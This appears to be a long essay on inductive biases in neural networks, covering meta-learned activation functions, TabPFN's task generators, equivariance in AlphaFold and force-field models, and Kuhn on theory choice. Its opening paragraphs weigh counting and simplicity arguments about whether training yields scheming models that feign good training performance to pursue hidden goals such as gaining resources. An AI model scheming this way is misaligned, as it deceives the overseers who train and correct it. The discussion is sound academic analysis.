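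Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict extreme overfitting, because far more functions fit the training data but fail on new cases than succeed on both. Yet networks usually generalise. One commenter objected that researchers had already worked hard to prevent overfitting, while nobody yet knows how to prevent scheming. The objection has some merit, but the networks that could fit random labels also generalised fairly well on real photographs without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

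Belrose and Pope's reply refutes the version of the counting argument that assumes equal probabilities, and the sampling experiments on untrained networks support the same conclusion. But the reply relies only on the premise that training strongly favours some outcomes over others, and it does not establish which goals training favours. A bias that helps networks recognise cats could still favour the wrong goal in a system that plans.

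The simplicity argument for scheming is that training favours simple goals and that schemers can have simpler goals than models with the intended ones. "Gain resources" may be easier to specify than everything developers want from an honest assistant. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of his report, Carlsmith discusses evidence that randomly initialised networks favour simple functions, but says he has not investigated it in depth. That evidence is about the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, often with only seven binary inputs. The argument depends on a much stronger premise, that training favours simplicity in one part of the model's internal workings, its goal. Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems have goals separate from their behaviour. If they are right, there is no separate goal whose simplicity could matter.

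Even if training favours simple goals, Carlsmith notes that a schemer needs extra reasoning, for example to decide that performing well in training serves its goal. If, to use invented numbers, a schemer's goal takes 100 bits to specify and the intended goal takes 500, the schemer has the shorter total description only if its extra reasoning adds fewer than 400 bits. A capable model may already be able to plan, so the extra reasoning could add few bits. But the schemer would still have to carry out that reasoning, so a bias towards fast computation would count against the schemer even where a bias towards short descriptions did not.

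## Experiments that change a network's bias

Researchers can test what a network's bias causes by changing the bias and seeing how the network then generalises. If a preference for simple functions makes networks bad at some task, networks with a weaker preference should do better at it. Larger initial weights weakened the preference in tanh networks, but this mainly increased errors on simple targets. Researchers can also search for a bias that suits a particular task, or train one into the network with artificial data.

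### Learners that change their own bias

In 1986, Paul Utgoff described a program that could extend the language in which it expressed its rules, which he called a shift of bias. For example, the lamp learner restricted to single switches had no rule left after the seventh answer. If it adds "and" and "or" to its language, it can express "A, or both B and C", which fits all seven answers. It keeps these words for the next lamp, so the new bias replaces the old one.

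Jonathan Baxter published a mathematical account of learning a bias in 2000. His learner receives examples from several related tasks and looks for a class of rules that contains a good rule for each of them. It then uses the same class for new tasks. In one of his results, the number of examples needed per task is roughly a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples needed to learn one task with a suitable class, and b is the number needed to find that class. If a were 100 and b were 10,000, a single task would take 10,100 examples, while a hundred tasks would take only 200 each.

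Researchers now call this approach meta-learning. It uses many tasks to learn the settings with which a learner starts each new task. For a neural network, these could be the initial weights or part of the architecture.

### Searching for an activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to design new activation functions. They chose to change the activation function because their earlier sampling of untrained networks had shown that it strongly affects a network's preference for simple functions.

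They described each activation function by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points between −5 and 5, with straight lines joining the points. This is a linear spline. To imitate ReLU, the heights would be zero at all the negative points and equal to the point's position at all the positive ones. Other heights give waves, steps or irregular zigzags. The search for good heights has two loops:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a validation set, and give the network new random weights.
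2. In the inner loop, train the weights on the training set without changing the activation function.
3. In the outer loop, calculate how a small change in each height would have affected the trained network's loss on the validation set, and adjust the heights to reduce that loss.
4. Start again with new weights and a new split.

The fresh weights and splits prevent the search from tailoring the activation function to one network. After the search, the researchers fixed the activation function and trained new networks with it in the usual way. To save computing time, they searched with narrow networks and traced the effect of each height through only the last few training steps, typically five. All the experiments ran on one laptop.

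The outer loop rewards good predictions on the validation set, regardless of how simple the network's function is. Teney and colleagues measured complexity only afterwards, as the total variation of a network's output along straight paths between training examples with different labels. So the search did not directly select for complexity, even if the best networks computed more complex functions.

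### Images as categories and as numbers

The learned activation functions gave about the same accuracy as ReLU on four standard image classification datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN). When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth curve very similar to GELU, a variant of ReLU already in wide use. When it started with all heights at zero, it found wave-like functions that worked about as well. Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers had reached a nearly optimal design for images by trial and error.

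This conclusion applies only to the choice of activation function in small, plain networks. Other parts of a network's bias can matter a lot for images, since convolutional networks classify CIFAR-10 much more accurately than plain ones.

The results changed when the same networks had to do regression, predicting the class as a single number instead of a category. On MNIST, for example, a network had to output a value close to 7 for a picture of a seven. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks with four hidden layers, after rounding each output to the nearest class.

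| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

Each learned activation function outperformed ReLU on the dataset it was learned from, by between 1.2 and 11.2 percentage points. The networks that used them also computed more complex functions. In regression, networks that computed more complex functions tended to be more accurate, but in classification there was no clear relationship between complexity and accuracy. These results support the explanation that ReLU's bias toward simple functions was limiting the networks' performance.

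However, the gain may come partly from something other than better generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, with one hidden layer, ReLU scored 53.1 per cent and an activation function chosen by validation loss scored 57.2 per cent. When the outer loop minimised training loss instead, the score was 56.7 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing for generalisation. This task may simply be hard to fit with a small ReLU network. On SVHN, networks with learned activation functions also differed in accuracy from ReLU networks with the same total variation, so the search must have changed more than the level of complexity.

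### Tables

Neural networks have often done worse on tables than boosted decision trees, which combine many small flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about individual columns. In a table of electricity prices, the price might change sharply between Saturday and Monday even though the two days are coded as similar numbers. A flowchart can represent this jump with one question, while a network that favours gradual changes needs more data to learn it.

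Teney and colleagues tested this on 16 two-class datasets. Plain ReLU networks generally did worse than trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and so did tanh when the researchers multiplied its input by a number tuned to each dataset. The best networks learned a separate activation function for each column of the table and sometimes did better than trees. Like trees, they produced sharp boundaries at particular values of individual columns.

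They also checked whether complex functions were rare in these networks. After training, they moved the weights in random directions and measured the complexity of the resulting functions. Weight settings near the best networks computed even more complex functions than the trained networks did. So the new architecture made complex functions more common, and gradient descent could reach them without finding unusual settings.

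The best level of complexity varied across the tabular datasets. On some, simple functions did best and ReLU was nearly as good as the alternatives. Replacing ReLU with a single activation function that favours complexity would therefore help on some datasets and hurt on others.

### Shortcuts and grokking

Teney and colleagues repeated the test with ten classes, using images that combine a handwritten digit and a photograph. ReLU networks used only the digit. When only the photograph predicted the label, their accuracy was 10 per cent, which is chance.

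The researchers then learned two activation functions, one with validation images in which only the digit was informative and one with images in which only the photograph was. The second function replaced the networks' original bias, making them rely more on the photograph even though the ambiguous training data were the same. However, their accuracy on photographs stayed below that of networks trained with the photograph as the only cue, and with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. The method also needs validation data that separate the cues, so someone has to know which cue is reliable, and a developer who had such data could train on them directly.

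The clearest gains came on small algorithmic tasks. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and grokking essentially disappeared. The learned functions for modular addition looked like sine waves, which makes sense because the general algorithm that networks learn for this task treats numbers as angles, and a sine wave provides the repeating pattern directly.

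Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking results from a mismatch between the task and the network's bias. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' explanation, since a suitable activation function could remove the delay by making the general solution quick to learn. However, some networks with the new bias lost test accuracy when trained for longer, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked kept theirs.

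### How strong the bias should be

The best strength of the simplicity bias varies even among image tasks. Chang and colleagues adjusted it in the image-text model CLIP. In versions based on ResNet, they replaced ReLU with a curve that is ordinary ReLU at β = 1 and becomes smoother as β decreases. In a version based on a vision transformer, they rescaled the output of the normalisation layers.

The researchers fine-tuned the models and tested them on ordinary and shifted data. On CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets in the same style, both ResNets did best at β = 0.7. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, they did best at 0.9. The transformer started with a stronger simplicity bias than the ResNets. On iWildCam, it improved when its bias was weakened, while the ResNets improved when theirs was strengthened. This would be expected if the best level of simplicity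 bias for the task lies between the levels the two designs started with.

Most of the differences were small. For the smaller ResNet, average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 tests rose from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent. Its average score on iWildCam rose from 34.9 to 36.6, entirely because its score on ordinary test data rose from 42.5 to 46.2. Its score on shifted data fell slightly, from 27.4 to 27.0. The loss of robustness was larger. Under one standard adversarial attack, the same network's accuracy fell from 41.2 per cent at β = 1 to 26.6 per cent at β = 0.7.

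The choice of complexity proxy also affects whether the experiment appears to change the bias. Total variation, the measure that Teney and colleagues used, showed almost no difference between versions of the smaller ResNet with different values of β. Chang and colleagues therefore compared how strongly the network reacted to coarse and fine details of a picture. The ratio of the two rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.39 at β = 0.7, which they interpret as a stronger simplicity bias.

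### Writing a prior as a generator of tasks

It is hard to tell from a network's activation function which functions the network will favour. A more explicit way to set this bias is to train the network on artificial tasks generated by a program, because people can read the program to see what kinds of tasks the network is being trained to handle.

TabPFN, a series of models for tabular data, uses this method. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the company Prior Labs, describes how its generator makes a table:

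1. Choose the numbers of rows and columns.
2. Draw a random diagram of causes and effects without loops. For instance, floor area and district might both affect a house's price.
3. Fill in the variables that have no causes, then calculate each effect from its causes, using randomly chosen formulas and some random noise.
4. Pick one variable as the target and some of the others as the columns from which to predict it.
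5. Apply some final processing to the table.

A transformer learns to predict missing target values in many such tables. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which adapts the method to grouping data, reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million artificial tables. After training, the model can fill in missing target values in a real table by in-context learning, without changing its weights.

With enough training, the predictions should approach

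**p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ**

where D is the part of the table with known answers, x is a new row and y is its answer. Each π is a process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that the generator produces often and that fit D well.

Suppose a generator produces a million lamps, of which 10,000 follow switch A and 1,000 follow each of the three other rules that fit the first six answers. Of the 13,000 lamps that fit, 2,000 are on at 011. An ideal network trained on this generator would therefore give a probability of 2,000/13,000, or about 15 per cent, that a new lamp with the same six answers is on at 011. A programmer could change this prediction by making the generator produce more selector switches and retraining the network.

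Prior Labs has revised its generator in a similar way. According to *TabPFN-3*, version 2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating patterns, so the developers changed the formulas that produce waves, and version 3 did well on both slow and fast oscillations. They also added tables that change over time and tasks whose test rows lie outside the range of the training rows, so that the model would learn to extrapolate.

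*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on the version released that September, describes further additions. The generator now produces more realistic tables with thousands of columns, with columns that contain very many categories, and with test rows from a group missing from the training rows, as when predicting results for a new hospital.

Other developers have put different assumptions into their generators. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the artificial data for TabICL and Amazon's Mitra includes data generated with decision trees as well as data generated from causal diagrams. The decision-tree data may give a network the same bias toward sharp boundaries that Teney and colleagues produced with activation functions. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Google's TabFM was trained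 on hundreds of millions of artificial tables.

### What better generators achieve

Two developers make competing claims for their own models. Prior Labs reports that its TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first on seven benchmarks. On TabArena, a collection of 51 real datasets, the family's most accurate version beat the best conventional method in 96 per cent of comparisons and the best rival model pretrained on many tables in 57 per cent. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reports that Amazon's new model, trained on a wider mix of artificial data, leads the single models on TabArena.

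On BeyondArena, a benchmark with more varied and difficult tables, carefully tuned conventional networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables and on tables where the test rows came from a new group or a later time. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods on new groups and later times, so some of its weakness there may come from the size of the tables.

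These results show that a network trained on artificial tables can do very well on real ones, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of any particular change to the generator. TabPFN-3.5 has about four times as many parameters as TabPFN-3 and encodes numbers differently, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the new artificial tables. A more direct test would be to compare two copies of the same network, one trained on tables from the old generator and the other on tables from the new one.

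The generator also differs from the prior the network learns, because training only approximates the ideal average and the architecture has biases of its own. People found version 2.5's trouble with rapid oscillations by testing the trained model. Reading the generator's code would have shown whether such patterns were present, but not how well the network had learned them.

### Giving language models a head start

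The same idea works for language. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths took a Bayesian model of how people learn linguistic patterns and transferred its prior to a neural network, a process they call distillation. They sampled artificial languages from the prior and had a network learn each one from a few examples. After each language, they adjusted the network's initial weights so it would learn the next one better. The resulting network could learn new formal patterns from little data, as the Bayesian model could. Unlike the Bayesian model, it could also learn from large amounts of ordinary English.

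A simpler method is to train the network on artificial text first and then on natural language, without an outer loop. Michael Hu and colleagues tried this in 2025 with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Some of these languages had nested structure, like brackets that must close in the right order. Sentences have similar structure, as in "the keys that the man lost are here", where "are" agrees with "keys" rather than "man".

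Hu and colleagues trained a language model with a billion parameters on about 1.6 billion tokens of natural language. When they first trained the model on a formal language made up of strings of brackets, it reached the same loss with a 33 per cent smaller token budget and generalised better on tests of grammar. The strings contain no English words or facts, so the benefit presumably came from learning to track which parts of a sequence belong together. Some attention heads that the model acquired from the formal language remained important for its performance on grammar after it was trained on natural language.

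A bias stored in initial weights can be less permanent than one built into the architecture. Teney and colleagues point out that long fine-tuning can erase the effect of the initial weights, whereas an activation function stays in place throughout training. The attention heads in Hu and colleagues' experiment show that initial weights can have lasting effects, but developers would have to check whether they do in each model.

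### Comparing two priors

One way to choose between priors is to compare the probability each assigns to the training labels. If the labels contain no errors, this probability is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit them.

Suppose prior A gives these functions a total probability of 2^(−20) and prior B gives them 2^(−10). About one in a million functions drawn at random from A will fit the data, compared with one in 1,024 from B. The ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is 2^(−10) / 2^(−20) = 1,024 in favour of B. Someone who initially thought A was 1,000 times as plausible as B should now consider them almost equally plausible.

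Sampling can measure these probabilities only for very small datasets. For larger ones, researchers can use prequential coding, as Marty and colleagues did, in which a learner predicts the labels one at a time. If the learner's predictions follow from its prior by Bayesian updating, and the labels take n bits to transmit, then the prior gave the full set of labels a probability of 2^(−n). In that case, labels that take 20 bits under prior A and 10 bits under prior B are 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable under prior B.

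A high score on the training labels does not guarantee good predictions, as the lamp example shows. A prior that treats all 256 rules as equally likely gives the first six answers a probability of 4/256, or 1/64. A prior divided equally among the eight rules that use at most one switch gives them a probability of 1/8, eight times as high, because only "the lamp follows A" fits. A third prior, divided equally among the selector rule and seven rules that contradict the answers, also gives them a probability of 1/8, but its predictions for both missing settings are the opposite of the second prior's. Only new answers could distinguish between the second and third priors.

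The comparison also has to account for any search that came before it. Someone who has already seen the labels can write a prior that gives them a probability of 1, which would beat priors written without seeing the labels. If prior B was the best of 1,024 priors that had seemed equally plausible beforehand, identifying it among them takes 10 bits, which brings its total to 20 bits, the same as A's. Teney and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing activation functions on validation data and reporting accuracy on separate test data.

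### The regress of biases

A method that learns a bias needs a bias of its own. Teney and colleagues overstate the case when they describe their splines as unbiased. When they replaced the straight lines between points with flat steps, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST regression fell from 57.2 to 55.1 per cent. The starting point also mattered, since the search for an image classifier ended near GELU from one start and at wave-like functions from another. A third loop could choose the spline type and the starting point, but it would need its own assumptions, because the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the whole system regardless of how many loops it has.

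The best reply is that the outer bias can be much weaker than the one it replaces. A search that can arrive at ReLU, a sine wave or a zigzag assumes less about the task than a network with any one of these built in. The outer bias also applies to many tasks, so more data are available to test it. Suppose an activation function takes 400 bits to describe, or 8 bits for each of 50 heights. If only one task uses it, it has to save more than 400 bits on that task's labels to shorten the total description. If 22 tasks share it, it has to save only about 18 bits on each. Baxter's formula has the same kind of saving, because the data needed to find a good class are divided among all the tasks.

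Teney and colleagues ran such a test on 22 algorithmic tasks. ReLU networks averaged 19.9 per cent accuracy. Networks with an activation function learned on a single task averaged 54.0 per cent, and most of the tasks in that average had not been used to learn the function. An activation function learned on all 22 tasks reached 61.5 per cent, but this figure is less informative because the function was tested on the same tasks it was learned on.

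The image regression results are much less encouraging. Activation functions learned on one dataset and tested on another beat ReLU in only four of twelve cases, and three of those four were on CIFAR-10, where ReLU did very badly. The function learned on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on MNIST from 76.7 to 57.6 per cent, even though both tasks involve assigning numbers to small images.

Baxter's guarantee has the same limit, because it covers new tasks only if they come from the same source as the earlier ones. Testing across tasks can therefore justify a bias for a family of tasks, but someone still has to judge whether the next task belongs to that family.

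## Scientific models whose built-in assumptions were changed

Many networks that model molecules and materials have a built-in assumption that the laws of physics are the same whichever way an object faces. Because this assumption is explicit, designers can remove or weaken it, and anyone can test whether a trained network's predictions are consistent with it.

### Equivariance and a rotated molecule

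Take a molecule of two hydrogen atoms, stretch it slightly and lay it along the x-axis. Each atom feels a pull towards the other. Suppose the force on the left-hand atom is (2, 0, 0) in some unit. If we give the molecule a quarter turn so that it lies along the y-axis, its energy stays the same, and the force on that atom becomes (0, 2, 0), which is the old force turned in the same way. A network f is equivariant if its predictions always follow this pattern, so that

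**f(gA) = g f(A)**

for every arrangement of atoms A and every rotation g. A quantity such as energy, which does not change at all, is called invariant.

An ordinary network is not guaranteed to be equivariant, and might predict a force of 2.00 in one orientation and 1.94 in another. Designers can prevent this by building the network only from operations that preserve equivariance. This is a restriction bias, because it excludes every function that treats orientations differently. They can instead train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples, a form of data augmentation. The network can still express any function, but usually learns the symmetry only approximately.

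### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*) predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Its final stage, the structure module, attaches a set of axes, called a frame, to each amino acid and uses angles to describe how the side chains twist. When a protein turns, its frames turn with it, so positions measured relative to the frames stay the same. *MoDAFold*, a paper on mutant proteins, describes AlphaFold 2 as having an "equivariant attention architecture".

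In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. This module is trained to predict the true positions of atoms from positions with random noise added. Training with little noise teaches it local details such as bonds, and training with a lot of noise teaches it the overall shape. To predict a new structure, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. It works directly on coordinates, without frames or equivariant operations, and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted examples.

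Abramson and colleagues found that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module only modestly affected its accuracy. The module's frames and angles were also awkward for AlphaFold 3, which had to handle DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules as well as proteins. The new diffusion module removed the need for the carefully tuned penalties that had kept AlphaFold 2's structures chemically plausible. The network worked without built-in rotational equivariance, so they left it out to simplify the design, and the model had to learn the symmetry from rotated training examples.

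AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than strong specialised tools in all but one of the categories tested. Abramson and colleagues report that it greatly outperformed Vina, a standard program for predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, on 428 such complexes, although Vina had information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. It also improved on its predecessor for single proteins and for proteins that bind to one another, especially antibodies.

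The changes in AlphaFold 3 also had drawbacks. The model sometimes predicts orderly structure in protein regions that have none. To reduce this, the developers added to the training data an earlier AlphaFold model's predictions, which show such regions as long, loose loops. The new network thus learned from data a behaviour the older one already had. AlphaFold 3 also predicts overlapping atoms in some large complexes, and it got a molecule's handedness wrong in 4.4 per cent of cases on the small-molecule benchmark.

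Losing equivariance does not explain these errors. A rotation-equivariant network can still predict the wrong mirror image, and Abramson and colleagues attribute the invented structure to the switch to diffusion. Comparing AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 cannot show how much of the improvement came from dropping equivariance, because the developers also redesigned the main body of the network, greatly reduced its processing of related protein sequences and trained it on a wider range of molecules. The comparison does suggest caution in crediting a model's success to its most distinctive part. According to the review *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology*, AlphaFold 3's structure module abandons almost everything that people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful.

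Published case histories are also a biased sample, because a team that removes a symmetry and gets a worse model has little to report. AlphaFold 3, by contrast, received considerable attention for removing one, as Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) note in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. We therefore cannot tell from such successes how often removing an assumption helps. Training rival designs on the same data and reporting all the results is more informative.

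### Whether built-in symmetry helps at scale

Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer of similar overall structure. Both networks had to predict where solid objects in simulated collisions would be a moment later. The researchers trained each network with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and at every amount of training the equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard one.

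In the fitted curves, the equivariant network's advantage falls from a factor of about 2.3 at the smallest compute budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true factor could be constant. The equivariant network also used the hardware less efficiently, and training times for the same number of operations could differ by as much as a factor of ten.

The equivariant network's lead was much larger with little data, but data augmentation removed it once the standard transformer had trained thousands of times on randomly transformed copies of the same examples. Brehmer and colleagues say their study cannot settle the question in its title because it covers one task and two kinds of network.

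Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, asked the same question about atomic forces. Physicists can calculate these forces from quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow, so they train networks called interatomic potentials to predict the results. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples. For each, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the computing used and γ ranged from 0.142 for the unconstrained network to 0.403 for the one with the most detailed equivariant features. The table uses their exponents to show how much the loss falls with ten times as much computing, or with ten times as much data when data are the limiting factor.

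| Network | Geometric information it uses | Ten times the computing | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 28% | 51% |
| EGNN | Equivariant arrows | 33% | 59% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 44% | 68% |
| eSEN | More detailed equivariant features | 60% | 82% |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found it roughly constant. Data augmentation also helped less than in Brehmer and colleagues' study. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, adding rotated copies kept the unconstrained network from overfitting, but its loss still fell with the same small exponent and eSEN's lead kept growing. Adding a penalty for asymmetric predictions required about six times as much computation per training step and left the exponent unchanged. Ngo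 and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not rely on the network to discover symmetries.

However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information from four atoms in each message between parts of the network, which could help it regardless of symmetry. A comparison between two versions of eSEN is better controlled. Raising the level of geometric detail from 2 to 4 made the loss fall faster as computing increased, but both versions were equivariant, so this is evidence for detailed features more than for the symmetry constraint. Each model also had to fit on a single graphics processor, and the study left out a form of pretraining that developers of a leading unconstrained model use.

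### Accurate force models without the guarantee

Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, argue for learning rotational symmetry from data. Their network, the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), does not have this symmetry built in and trains on rotated examples. They argue that equivariant networks require much more computation when a quantity varies with direction in a complicated way. Angular order measures this complexity and is 0 for an energy, 1 for a force and 6 or more for some descriptions of electrons. In a simple implementation, computation grows with the sixth power of the order, so doubling the order multiplies the computation by 64. Designers therefore usually keep only features up to order 4 and combine them to reach higher orders.

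This shortcut can fail even though the symmetry is real. Around an atom whose neighbours are arranged like the corners of an octahedron, features of orders 1 to 3 cancel out, so a network limited to those orders has no directional information to combine. Abbott and colleagues tested this on gold, whose atoms have nearly this arrangement. They fitted MACE, an equivariant network, to one structure of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. MACE did well on quantities up to the order of its own features. It could also fit quantities that it could reach only by combining features, but its predictions of them on the other structures were often no better than predicting zero. It could not fit quantities of still higher order at all. The restriction was harmful here because the orders had been limited to reduce computation, and a version of MACE with enough orders generalised well.

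This argument is stronger for electron densities than for forces, which have an angular order of only 1. On densities and several other properties, PET matched or beat published reference models and took less compute to run, and larger versions were more accurate and closer to exact equivariance. Abbott and colleagues also describe PET as already competitive at predicting energies and forces. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) instead steers a standard transformer towards the symmetry with an additional training objective that acts on its internal representations.

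Accuracy on test data does not show how well such networks have learned the symmetry. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, measured this directly in 64 pretrained models. They rotated a small cluster of atoms at random and checked whether the predicted energy stayed the same and the predicted forces rotated with it. Most model families with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98 out of 1. Three unconstrained families, PET, ORB and AllScAIP, scored close to 0, although the reported test errors are small for all 64 models.

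These low scores may reflect only small errors, because the scale is very strict. The score is e^(−d/0.001), where d is the deviation from exact symmetry, so a deviation of 0.001 scores 0.37 and one of 0.01 scores less than 0.0001. A model can therefore score almost zero and still be accurate enough for many purposes. Abbott and colleagues found that approximate equivariance had little effect on most of the physical quantities they calculated. But small errors can build up in a long simulation, for example by slowly distorting a crystal that should keep its shape.

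Some equivariant designs guarantee correct behaviour under rotation but not under reflection, so mirror images can be used to test whether a network has learned the missing symmetry from training. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that some networks without this guarantee had learned reflection symmetry to the limit of numerical precision, while several large models had not, including the UMA models, which scored between 0.13 and 0.18. Averaging such a model's predictions for a structure and its mirror image restores the symmetry without retraining, but doubles the computation needed to run the model.

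The clearest before-and-after comparison concerns a different assumption, that forces are the slope of a single energy function. Real atomic forces satisfy this, and a simulation that violates it can fail to conserve energy. ORB-v3 comes in two versions. One calculates forces from the energy, and the other predicts them directly, which is faster. On a test of whether the forces match the energy as two atoms move apart, the energy-based version scored 0.82 and the direct version scored 0.21. Because the designers changed one assumption and kept the main network, the difference between the versions is much easier to interpret than the one between AlphaFold 2 and 3.

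Designers can revise this choice later. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh describe a procedure in which developers pretrain a network to predict forces directly, then remove the force output and fine-tune the network to calculate forces from the energy it predicts. Hänseroth and Dreßler do not recommend excluding any type of model, since a faster one may be better for screening many materials.

The dispute over equivariance remains unresolved. Controlled comparisons favour built-in symmetry but use fairly small models. Some large models without the constraint do well, but they differ from their rivals in too many ways to show whether removing it helped. Guaranteed symmetry still seems safer for tasks with limited data and for simulations that depend on exact symmetry.

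### Learning how much of a symmetry to keep

All these designers knew that the symmetry held. Designers who are unsure whether a symmetry holds can use relaxed equivariance, in which training adjusts how strictly the network follows the symmetry. The soft preference for rotational symmetry that Wilson describes is an example. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (Wang, Hofgard and colleagues, 2023) uses a version whose learned weights also show which symmetries fail.

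An ordinary equivariant convolution applies the same filter in several orientations and weights them equally. The relaxed version gives each orientation its own adjustable weight. These weights start out equal, so the untrained network is exactly equivariant. They stay equal if the data have the full symmetry, because training then changes them all by the same amount, but some become unequal if the output has less symmetry than the input.

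Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four weights, one each for rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. When it learned to turn a square into a square, all four weights stayed equal. When it learned to turn a square into a rectangle, the weights for 0 and 180 degrees stayed equal, as did those for 90 and 270, but the two pairs took different values. This matches the symmetry of a rectangle, which looks the same after a half turn but not after a quarter turn. When the output was an irregular shape, all four weights differed.

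They then applied the method to barium titanate, a crystal whose atoms form a cubic pattern at high temperatures. When it cools to about 120 °C, the titanium ion shifts away from the centre of the cube and the crystal loses some of its symmetry. It loses more as it cools further. They trained one network to turn the cubic structure into the first of these less symmetric forms and another to turn it into the second. Each layer had 48 weights, one for every rotation or reflection that leaves a cube unchanged. After training, the operations whose weights still matched the weight for "no change" numbered 8 for the first form and 4 for the second, and were exactly the symmetries crystallographers had already established.

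This is the closest any of these networks comes to indicating that one of its assumptions has failed. The test was easy, though, because each network only had to relate one known structure to another. Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on simulated turbulent flow, where the symmetry appears only in the statistics of many frames. The weights showed that large eddies depend on direction and the smallest hardly do, as a long-standing hypothesis in fluid physics predicts.

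The method's designers acknowledge two limits. Someone has to choose the largest possible set of symmetries in advance, and training can only reveal which symmetries in that set are broken. The method may also fail if the same input can lead to several equally likely outcomes. For instance, the titanium ion could shift towards any of the cube's six faces. If the data included all six shifts, the dataset as a whole would be symmetric even though each crystal was not.

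Training overrides the initial preference for symmetry here, but only in the network being trained. A new network of the same design would start with equal weights again. People also have to interpret the result. In another test, networks learned to predict the swing of a pendulum, using one weight for time running forwards and another for time running backwards. The two weights stayed equal without friction and moved apart when friction was added. This difference showed that the direction of time mattered, but the researchers already knew that friction was the reason.

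## How built-in biases differ from deliberate theoretical commitments

In the pendulum test, the network's weights encoded that the direction of time mattered, but only the researchers knew that friction was the reason. Their belief about friction is a theoretical commitment, an assumption that someone holds knowingly, can state, and can defend or give up for reasons. A preference for simple theories can also be a commitment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, many scientists and philosophers still hold that simpler theories are preferable, other things being equal. Although this sounds like a network's simplicity bias stated in words, philosophers disagree about what the preference means and what could justify it.

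### Kuhn on values that conflict

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory. It should agree with observations, be consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, and explain much more than the facts that first prompted it. It should also be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated, and fruitful, leading to new findings. Kuhn thinks these values are vital to science, but he denies that they dictate each choice between theories.

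One reason is that the values are imprecise. Copernicus had the planets move around the Sun, while Ptolemy had them move around the Earth. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either system, so neither was simpler in that sense. But to explain the general features of these motions, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared greatly about this second kind of simplicity, although most astronomers calculated positions for a living and would more naturally have thought of the first.

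The values can also conflict. A moving Earth contradicted the accepted explanations of how stones fall and how water pumps work, so Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, so accuracy did not settle the matter.

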